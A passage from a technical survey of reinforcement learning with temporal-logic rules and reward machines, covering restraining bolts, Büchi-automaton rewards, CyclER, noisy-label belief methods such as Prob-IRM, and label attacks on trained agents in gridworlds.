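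The wrong formulas were still useful over much of each task, because the kitchen did need cleaning and the goal was usually down or to the right. Jiang and colleagues leave adversarial advice, which is written to hinder the learner, for future work. Their theorem already covers its effect on the optimum, but it does not limit how much a bad first guess can delay learning.

The comparison with the shield also depends on the formula being advice. If the robot must keep the person in sight, the shielded robot's lower reward is a consequence of meeting that requirement, and the shaped robot fails to meet it by staying in the corridor. A correct potential cannot enforce a requirement that lowers the base reward, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

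### Restraining bolts

To enforce a requirement through rewards, the designer has to change which policy is optimal. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) did this by giving the agent a reward, on top of its own, for satisfying a temporal-logic formula. They named the method after the device that owners in *Star Wars* attach to a droid to restrict its behaviour.

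The agent and the bolt can have different sensors. In the video game Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The agent observes the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, and it earns a reward for each brick it breaks. The bolt detects which bricks remain and gives a reward if the agent clears the columns from left to right. It also passes the state of its automaton to the agent, because the agent's own observations don't show which column comes next.

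De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent with these inputs can learn an optimal policy for the sum of the two rewards. However, one step of the proof assumes that the bolt's other information has no effect on what happens next once the agent's state and the automaton's state are known. This assumption fails in one of their examples, a robot that serves drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors. The robot cannot detect ages, but whether serving a drink breaks the rule depends on the guest's age. The robot could learn whom to refuse if each guest stood in the same place every time, but not if the guests changed places.

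An optimal policy for the sum of the two rewards can also break the rule. If obeying reduces the agent's own reward by 5 and the bolt adds 3, the best policy is to disobey. De Giacomo and colleagues note that setting the bolt's rewards requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards, and they leave the choice of scale outside the paper's scope.

The experiments create little conflict between the two rewards, since a Breakout agent can clear every brick in the required order. An agent that could also shoot bricks learned to follow the order in a five-minute run, while one that could only move the paddle needed an hour on a slightly smaller wall. Episodes ended as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy the formula, so an agent that broke the rule also lost its own later rewards. In a task that never ends, the designer has to decide how to reward a formula that no finite run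 can show to be true or false, and how large that reward must be.

### Automata for tasks without an end

*FlatWorld* is a two-dimensional world with a red, a yellow, a green and a blue region. One rule for it is "visit red, yellow and green again and again, and never enter blue".

The usual tool for such rules is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the rule above, the automaton reaches its accepting state each time the agent completes a round, and entering blue sends it to a state from which it can never accept. The sets of endless runs that Büchi automata can describe are called omega-regular, and they include every set that LTL can express as well as some that it can't. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a growing trend towards such specifications for continuing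 tasks.

Some formulas require the automaton to guess. For "eventually stay at the charging station forever", it has to guess the moment after which the agent will never leave. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton makes all its guesses before it reaches its accepting part, and after that each event determines the next state. The agent can treat the guess as an extra action. If it makes the guess and then leaves the station, the run fails.

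### When the automaton's reward misstates the formula

The obvious reward, 1 for each visit to an accepting state, can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare two policies. The first always makes an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second makes one on every step; otherwise it makes none. The first is certain to satisfy the formula but has an average reward of only 0.1. The second satisfies it half the time and has an average reward of 0.5, so a learner maximising average reward would choose it.

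This happens in a small example grid where one action guarantees that the agent can satisfy the rule forever. Another action leads to more frequent rewards with probability p and otherwise to failure, and it has the higher average reward whenever p is above 1/2. Raising the discount factor does not help, because for values close enough to 1, the discounted reward favours the same risky policy.

An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has several pairs of sets of transitions, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions from the first set only finitely often and transitions from the second set infinitely often. The method rewards one pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues show that this can fail even when some policy satisfies the formula with certainty.

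Their example is a two-by-two grid. The agent must eventually stay forever in either of the two cells next to the start, and it must never enter the blue cell diagonally opposite. From any cell, the action "go" moves it along the row with probability p and along the column with probability 1 − p. The right policy is to go once and then rest. But an agent that earns a reward in only one of the two good cells keeps moving if it lands in the other, and it may then enter the blue cell. If p is the chance of landing in the rewarded cell, its probability x of eventually resting there satisfies

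x = p + (1 − p)²x,

which gives x = 1/(2 − p). With p = 1/2, the agent satisfies the formula two-thirds of the time instead of always.

Hahn and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and reward the agent only for reaching an added end state. At each accepting transition, the run moves to this state with a small probability 1 − ζ. A run with k accepting transitions therefore reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart the transitions are. The slow but certain policy now scores 1 and the risky one 0.5.

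The value of ζ matters because some runs make accepting transitions for a while and then stop. A run that makes 20 and then no more violates the formula, but it reaches the end state with probability 0.88 if ζ = 0.9, 0.18 if ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 if ζ = 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite problem has a threshold below 1 such that, if ζ is above it, the policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

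One test used a model with two routes. The first has accepting transitions along the way but ends where no more are possible, and the second has none until it reaches a place where they continue forever. With low values of ζ, Q-learning still rated the routes as equally good after 20,000 episodes, while with higher values it chose the second, correct route. In theory, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimum if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, so the difficulty at low values was in telling similar estimates apart. In 21 small test models, including both counterexamples, a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the probabilities that the learner had found.

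The remaining weakness is that the agent reaches the end state very late when ζ is close to 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that training then needs long episodes. They propose a shaped reward equivalent to a discounted reward with a biased discount.

Other methods give rewards within each round. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) uses an automaton with several sets of accepting states and rewards the agent for reaching a set it has not yet visited in the current round. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) adds the record of unvisited sets to the state, so the policy can use it, and provides further guidance through potentials. In both papers the formula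 is the agent's only goal, and there is no separate environment reward.

### How large the rule's reward must be

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) require a policy to satisfy the temporal-logic formula with the greatest possible probability, even if that probability is less than one. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the highest environment reward.

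They measure satisfaction with a method called eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues introduced in 2023. The agent earns a reward at each visit to an accepting state, and the discount γ_φ applies once per visit instead of once per step. For a run with k visits, the total is

γ_φ + γ_φ² + … + γ_φᵏ = γ_φ(1 − γ_φᵏ) / (1 − γ_φ).

This is a constant multiple of Hahn and colleagues' probability of reaching the end state, with ζ = γ_φ. With γ_φ = 0.9, infinitely many visits give a total of 9, whether they come on every step or a thousand steps apart. V is the expected total over all runs.

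Let R be the ordinary discounted return from the environment's reward. The agent then maximises

R + λV,

where the weight λ determines how much the rule counts. To find a sufficient weight, Shah and colleagues assume that there is a gap ε between the highest possible V and the V of any policy that falls short of it. If every environment reward lies between Rmin and Rmax, their theorem states that any

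λ > (Rmax − Rmin) / (ε(1 − γ))

is enough. A policy that maximises R + λV then has the highest possible V and, among all policies with that V, the highest R.

For example, suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The environment's return R is then between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an agent that breaks the rule gains at most 100 and loses at least 0.1λ. If λ is above 1,000, the loss is always larger than the gain.

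The gap is in units of V, which depend on γ_φ. With γ_φ = 0.99, satisfying the formula forever has a value of 99. A policy that fails from the start with probability 0.001 and otherwise satisfies the formula forever loses about 0.1, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to a difference of only 0.1 percentage points in the probability of success. If the best rule-breaking policy were ten percentage points worse, the gap would be 9.9 and any λ above about 10.1 would be large enough.

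A gap always exists when the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, but it can vanish when there are infinitely many. Suppose a robot increases its return by x by driving closer to a cliff, and it falls with probability x². If V is 1 for a robot that stays on the road, the best x for the combined objective is 1/(2λ). With λ = 10, the robot's risk of falling is 0.25%. A larger λ reduces the risk but never removes it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that without a gap, the objective keeps favouring improvements in V, which may considerably reduce the environment reward.

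The designer rarely knows ε, so the theorem does not provide a usable number in most practical problems. Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune by experiment. Even with a sufficient λ, the policy with the highest V comes close to the greatest probability of satisfaction only if γ_φ is near 1, for the same reason ζ must be.

### Why the FlatWorld agent ignored the rule

Besides the coloured regions, FlatWorld contains small purple regions that give the agent a reward each time it visits one. The agent trained with the reward R + λV went to clusters of purple regions and kept visiting them, and it never completed a round of red, yellow and green.

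This agent's λ was already 1,000, so a low weight was not the obvious problem. V gives no reward until the agent has visited all three colours while avoiding blue, which random movement hardly ever achieves. Until the agent completes a round, it gets 0 from the rule however large λ is, while the purple rewards arrive early and often. The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which this agent never came close to learning.

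Shah and colleagues' Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) rewards progress within a round. Before training, a program lists every direct path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state and every cycle that leads from one accepting state to the next. If a path or cycle has n transitions, each transition is worth 1/n, so a completed round is worth 1.

The program decides which path to use only after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent visits red and then green before the run ends. The automaton in FlatWorld has three relevant paths:

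| Path to the accepting state | Credit for this run |
|---|---|
| All three colours at once | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 2/3 |

CyclER chooses the last path and gives the agent a reward of 1/3 for reaching red and another 1/3 for reaching green. Choosing a path in advance could have failed, because yellow and green do not overlap, so the agent can never complete the second path.

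Each transition earns credit only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, which rules out loops like repeatedly picking up a key for a bonus. The policy takes as input the list of transitions already used.

CyclER's rewards are not potential-based, because an agent that abandons a round keeps its partial credit. This credit changes the objective, but by a limited amount. An unfinished round is worth at most 1, while completing rounds forever is worth about 1/(1 − γ_φ), which is 200 for γ_φ = 0.995. Shah and colleagues prove that (1 − γ_φ)V, computed with CyclER's rewards, converges to the probability of satisfying the formula as γ_φ approaches 1. The proof assumes a bound on how long a run that violates the formula can keep visiting accepting states.

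### Results in three environments

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot worlds. In ZonesEnv, the robot has to visit four coloured zones repeatedly, and hazard areas give it small negative rewards. In ButtonsEnv, it has to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and bonus areas give it extra reward. In both robot worlds, CyclER also rewarded the robot for getting closer to its next target.

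All agents used PPO. The main baseline, LCER, uses the unshaped V and replays each experience with other automaton states, much as CRM does for reward machines. A second version of LCER trained on V alone. Two other baselines, TLTL and BHNR, compute a graded score for the whole formula. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run, followed by the average environment reward. Both averages are over policies trained with five random seeds and tested on longer runs.

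| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| LCER, V alone | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 / −4.0 | 0.0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 35.8 |

CyclER was the only method that reached an accepting state in all three environments. LCER collected more than twice as much environment reward as CyclER in FlatWorld by ignoring the rule. If the rule is a requirement, CyclER's 45.3 should be compared with the best reward an agent can get while obeying it, which Shah and colleagues do not compute.

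The paper provides a partial substitute, a second CyclER agent trained in FlatWorld without the environment's reward. This agent averaged 2.2 visits and incidentally collected 27.4 in environment reward, while the agent trained on both the rule and the reward averaged 2.0 visits and collected 45.3. The agent trained on both took small detours to purple regions on its way around the circuit, so it gained about 18 more in reward but completed slightly fewer rounds. The rule only requires the rounds to continue, so completing slightly fewer does not matter.

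Counting visits is an imperfect test of the rule because more frequent visits can come with a lower probability of satisfying the formula, as Hahn and colleagues' counterexamples show. Two visits in a run show that the agent can repeat the round, but not that it will continue. The averages also do not show how often it entered the blue region. One LCER agent trained on V alone completed a round and then turned back without making clear progress towards another.

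A simpler FlatWorld task helps separate the causes of LCER's failure. The agent had to alternate between red and yellow and avoid blue, with no purple rewards. LCER learned this task consistently, though CyclER learned it faster and scored higher. The unshaped reward can thus be enough when a round is short and no other reward competes with it.

Shah and colleagues also varied λ for CyclER in FlatWorld:

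| λ | Accepting visits | Environment reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

Between λ = 100 and λ = 300, the agent switched from ignoring the rule to following it, and its environment reward fell by about 40%. Raising λ further made little difference. This fits the theorem, since once λ is large enough, increasing it does not change which policies are optimal. The small drop from 37.2 to 34.3 may be noise, because the main experiment also used λ = 400 and gave 45.3.

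These experiments do not confirm that λ met the theorem's condition. FlatWorld used γ = 0.98, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a λ of 400 meets the condition only if the gap exceeds 0.125. Nobody has measured the gap. PPO also chooses among infinitely many stochastic policies, for which there may be no gap.

CyclER helps less when the automaton has few intermediate stages. For "eventually stay in x forever", with no measure of the distance to x, it gives the same reward as the unshaped method. Complicated formulas require more computation, because the program has to list every cycle and compare them all for each run. The automaton for ZonesEnv has only 8 states but 44 such cycles. Shah and colleagues noticed no serious slowdown at this size, but they expect computing time could matter for formulas with many more cycles.

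## Machines that misread events

In FlatWorld, the program could always identify the coloured region the agent had entered. A labelling function that relies on a camera or another sensor can miss an event or report one that did not occur. If it falsely reports coffee in the coffee task, the machine moves to u₁ although the agent has no coffee. The machine then waits for the agent to reach the office, so one wrong report affects every later step.

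Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. In one cell that contains only pyrite, the robot puts the probability of gold at 0.6. If the program treats every probability of at least 0.5 as a detection, the reward machine advances to its next state when the robot digs there, and the robot may take pyrite to the depot.

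The harm depends on where the reward comes from. Li and colleagues give the agent the true reward during training and use the unreliable detector only for the policy's input. Taking pyrite to the depot then earns nothing, so the robot can learn to dig elsewhere. They prove that the choice of detector does not change the optimal behaviour in this setting when the policy can use the full history of observations. A poor detector can still slow learning, but the objective changes only if the program also computes the rewards from the detector's output.

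### A probability for each machine state

A program can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the machine might be in, instead of committing to one state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses beliefs in a method called Prob-IRM, which also learns the machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous environments.

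In the office example, two of the 108 cells have coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time on every cell. If the agent visited each cell once, the sensor would on average report coffee correctly 1.98 times and falsely 1.06 times. A report of coffee is therefore true with probability only 1.98 / 3.04, or about 0.65. After one report, the belief is about 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁.

In general, if b(u) is the belief in state u and P(σ) is the probability that exactly the events in σ have just occurred, the new belief in u′ is

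b′(u′) = the sum of b(u) × P(σ) over all pairs (u, σ) with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′.

This update treats every reading as new evidence, which can make the program too confident. If the agent pushes against a wall and stays on the same cell, the sensor may repeat its reading. The belief in u₁ then rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96, although the repeated readings add no information. Li and colleagues warn that such errors can have dangerous results. They instead train a neural network to predict the machine state from the whole history, but this requires correct labels during training. Parac and colleagues keep the simpler update and report that the problem had little practical effect in their experiments.

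### The expected potential

With a belief, the potential becomes an average over machine states:

Φ(b) = the sum of b(u) × Φ(u) over all machine states u.

Prob-IRM sets Φ(u) to the number of machine states minus the number of transitions on the shortest path from u to the accepting state. The coffee machine here has four states (u₀, u₁, success and failure), so the potential is 4 for success and 3 for both u₀ and u₁. u₀ has the same potential as u₁ because it also has a direct transition to success, taken when coffee and office occur in the same step.

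In the example that both papers work through, the belief moves from certainty in u₀ to an even split between u₁ and success. The expected potential rises from 3 to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is

0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

This potential does not help the agent find the coffee, because moving with certainty from u₀ to u₁ earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as waiting in u₀.

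Parac and colleagues also compute the base reward from the belief, as the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. In this example the base reward is 0.5, so the agent receives 0.65 in total on this step, whether or not it has delivered any coffee.

### One false report under three designs

Suppose the camera falsely reports coffee whenever the agent steps on a shiny floor tile. Five steps after each false report, a second sensor detects the empty cup and returns the machine to u₀. The agent can reach the tile on step 2 and the office on step 6, while a real delivery takes 10 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

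| Design | Best policy for the combined reward | Its return | Return for real deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| True delivery reward, plus a fixed bonus of 0.1 for entering u₁ | Step on the tile every six steps, forever | 1.69 | 0 |
| True delivery reward, plus a potential of 0.1 in u₁ and 0 elsewhere | Deliver real coffee | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Delivery reward paid by the machine | Step on the tile, then go to the office | 0.951 | 0 |

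The false report lets the agent collect the fixed bonus repeatedly. With a correct camera, the agent could collect it only once, so the bonus would be harmless here.

With the potential, the agent gains 0.099 on the tile, loses 0.001 on each of the next four steps and loses 0.1 when the machine returns to u₀. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the error. The potential does not correct the policy's input, though. If the only way to the coffee crossed the tile, an agent following a policy based only on the cell and the reported machine state could still head for the office with an empty cup.

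In the third design, the machine's error changes the objective. Adding a safe potential would preserve this wrong objective and its optimal policy. Using beliefs does not help either if the camera gives the same report at the tile and at the coffee machine. With a belief of 0.65 after the report at both places, the false route is worth 0.65 × 0.951 = 0.62 and the real one 0.65 × 0.914 = 0.59.

Prob-IRM follows the third design, since its base reward depends on the belief. Yet it also assumes that the outcome of each episode, success or failure, is known with certainty, and it checks the machine against that outcome. Rewarding the agent for the true outcome instead would keep sensor errors out of the base reward.

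*RM-VLM*, in which a model that reads images acts as the labelling function, also computes its main reward from beliefs. The reward at each step is the change in the total reward that the machine is expected to have given so far. If later images make an event look less likely, the agent loses reward it gained earlier. The amount it loses is not adjusted for discounting, so with γ = 0.99, an agent that gains 0.5 from a false report and loses it five steps later still has a net discounted gain of about 0.025. If it could repeat this every ten steps, the discounted total would be about 0.26. *RM-VLM* makes some false reports less likely to count by building physical constraints into the machine, for example that a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open.

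### When the payments do not cancel

The cancellation in the second design requires the final potential to be 0. Parac and colleagues give success a potential of 4, and their published algorithm includes no reset at the end of an episode. The algorithm also stops an episode when the combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5. The even split in their example meets this condition, so the episode would end at that step. The agent would keep a potential of 3.5, with no later step to cancel it.

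This can reverse a choice. Suppose the agent can either reach the even split on step 1 or be certain of success on step 6, with γ = 0.9:

| | Even split on step 1 | Certain success on step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Base return computed from beliefs | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| With shaping and no reset | 0.65 | −0.28 |
| With shaping and a final potential of 0 | −2.50 | −2.41 |

Shaping without the reset makes the early, doubtful ending look better. With the reset, both returns fall by 3, so their order stays the same.

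In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and the agent had up to 500 steps for the coffee task. If the program kept the final potential, an agent that delivered the coffee on step 20 would receive about 3.3 more in shaping reward than one that ran out of time, compared with a discounted base reward of 0.83. This mostly encourages the right behavior where finishing the task is the only aim, but it could do harm where the agent has to weigh speed against certainty.

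The potential of the failure state also needs to be chosen carefully. Failure is infinitely far from success, so Parac and colleagues replace infinity with a large number. If that number is 100, the potential of failure is −96, and moving 1% of the belief from u₀ to failure lowers the expected potential by about 1, which is as much as the reward for a delivery.

*RM-VLM* sets the value of terminal machine states to 0, but this is enough only if the belief assigns all its probability to one state. If the episode ends with a belief of 0.65 in success and 0.35 in an earlier state, the earlier state still contributes 35% of its potential. So the program has to set the whole expected potential to 0 when the episode ends.

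A different problem arises if the policy does not receive the belief as input. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a learner that updates its estimates one step at a time, such as Q-learning, can fail.

Suppose two routes lead to the same hallway. The agent arrives with an expected potential of 3.5 if it crosses the shiny tile and 3 if it takes the other route. A learner that observes only the agent's position stores a single set of estimates for the hallway, so it can't apply the larger later deduction to the tile route alone. With γ close to 1, the potential therefore acts like a fixed bonus of about 0.5 for crossing the tile, no matter how often the agent takes each route. A learner that uses the total reward from complete episodes does not have this bias, although the shaping adds noise to its estimates.

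Both versions of Prob-IRM avoid most of this problem by giving the policy the belief as an input. The 2024 version stores its estimates in a table and truncates each probability to a fixed number of decimals, so some different beliefs share an entry. If the program computes the potential from the exact belief, a little of the bias could remain. Computing it from the truncated belief would remove the mismatch.

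### Experiments with noisy sensors

In the 2024 experiments, Parać and colleagues used three tasks in the office: deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, and visit places A, B, C and D in order. They set the probability that a noisy sensor's report was correct to 1, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first stage were noisy. Agents with a handcrafted machine learned all three tasks well, though they learned more slowly as noise increased. Prob-IRM often did as well in a similar number of episodes, but it did worse on the coffee and mail task at the highest noise level and on the four-place task at the two highest levels.

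When every sensor relevant to the coffee task was noisy, Prob-IRM still learned the task at 0.8 and 0.75. At 0.5, the runs did not finish within 24 hours, and the researchers consider 0.75 a practical limit.

In 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the table with PPO and added three tasks in the water world of coloured balls. They tested sensors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. One rival method, ISA, also learned a machine but treated every report as true. The other was PPO with a recurrent neural network, which can remember past observations without a machine. The paper presents the results as learning curves:

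| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, even worse with it than on coffee | Fails |
| A, B, C, D | Succeeds at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good without noise, does not converge with it | Fails |
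| Red, green, blue | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Succeeds at every noise level | Worse with noise | Learns more slowly but succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Succeeds at every noise level | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

Prob-IRM generally performed almost as well as PPO with a perfect handcrafted machine, but took longer because it had to learn the machine first. Most of its drop at 80% on the four places came from one difficult set of maps out of five. ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence of how it handles noise, because the program that learns its machine ran out of time.

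The scores exclude shaping rewards, so they are closer to the base objective than the training reward is. However, the score's description does not specify whether the remaining reward is based on the true outcome or on the belief. If it is based on the belief, an agent could score well by becoming wrongly confident that it has finished.

In the 2024 paper, shaping greatly reduced the number of episodes needed in the coffee task and raised the final score, especially with more noise. In the 2026 paper, agents with and without shaping reached similar final scores, and shaping sped up learning by about the same amount at every noise level. The 2026 result fits with shaping leaving the best policy unchanged, but a single easy task cannot rule out that shaping changes the best policy in other tasks.

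Prob-IRM outperformed the handcrafted machine when all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy. With the handcrafted machine, false readings moved a little belief to success on every step. If each step moved 0.5% of the remaining belief, the total would pass 0.5 after 139 steps and end the episode. By then, the agent would have earned about 0.5 in base reward, before discounting, for wandering around. The learned machine slowed this build-up. A machine that describes the task perfectly can therefore be a poor choice when the sensors are unreliable.

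Two further tests show the method's limits. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free examples become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. They also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which made different kinds of mistakes for different events. Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine then scored similarly, but neither reached the best score.

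### Attacks on trained agents

Attackers can also cause sensor errors. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) tested agents in three small worlds where they could see only part of their surroundings. The agents had already been trained with correct labels, so wrong labels could give the policy a false record of its progress but could not change the objective it had learned.

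False events caused more failures than missing events. When half of the labels contained false events, agents trained with shaping failed in 79% of episodes in Keys World and 7% in Symbol World. When half of the labels had events missing, they failed in 64% and 0.01%. The failures in Symbol World were rare but serious, because the agent chose the wrong symbol and pursued the wrong goal.

Shaping during training gave little protection against random errors. When half of the labels had events missing, agents in Cookie World failed in about 12% of episodes with or without shaping. Shaping helped more against attacks that hid selected events. Under the strongest attack in one group, it reduced the failure rate from 80% to 20.5% in Cookie World and from 70% to about 48% in Symbol World, but only from 100% to 95% in Keys World.

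The share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the damage they cause. One attack altered less than 1% of the labels and still made an agent in Keys World fail 67% of the time. Nodari had only one agent trained without shaping in that world, so the exact figure may not be typical.

These results do not contradict the theorem on safe shaping. Two policies can be equally good when every label is correct but behave differently when a label is wrong, and shaping can affect which of them the learner finds.

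### Machines learned during training

Prob-IRM starts with a machine that never leaves its first state, so the agent initially receives no reward for completing the task. It collects sequences of noisy readings together with the true outcome of each episode. It then samples several plausible sequences of events from each sequence of readings and searches for a simple machine that explains most of the outcomes. If the machine's predictions later become too inaccurate, Prob-IRM learns a new machine and trains a new policy from scratch.

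Shaping may begin while the machine is still wrong. If the base reward came from the environment, a potential computed from a wrong machine would not change the best policy. In Prob-IRM the wrong machine also supplies the base reward, so the agent trains on the wrong objective until the program replaces the machine. Parać and colleagues argue that shaping is still useful because it encourages the agent to do what the machine describes, which soon produces episodes that contradict the machine.

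This correction depends on the agent encountering a contradiction. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after visiting the coffee machine. A program that prefers simple machines would learn only the rule "reach the office", since that rule predicts every outcome correctly in that building. If someone later opened a second door to the office, the same machine would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.
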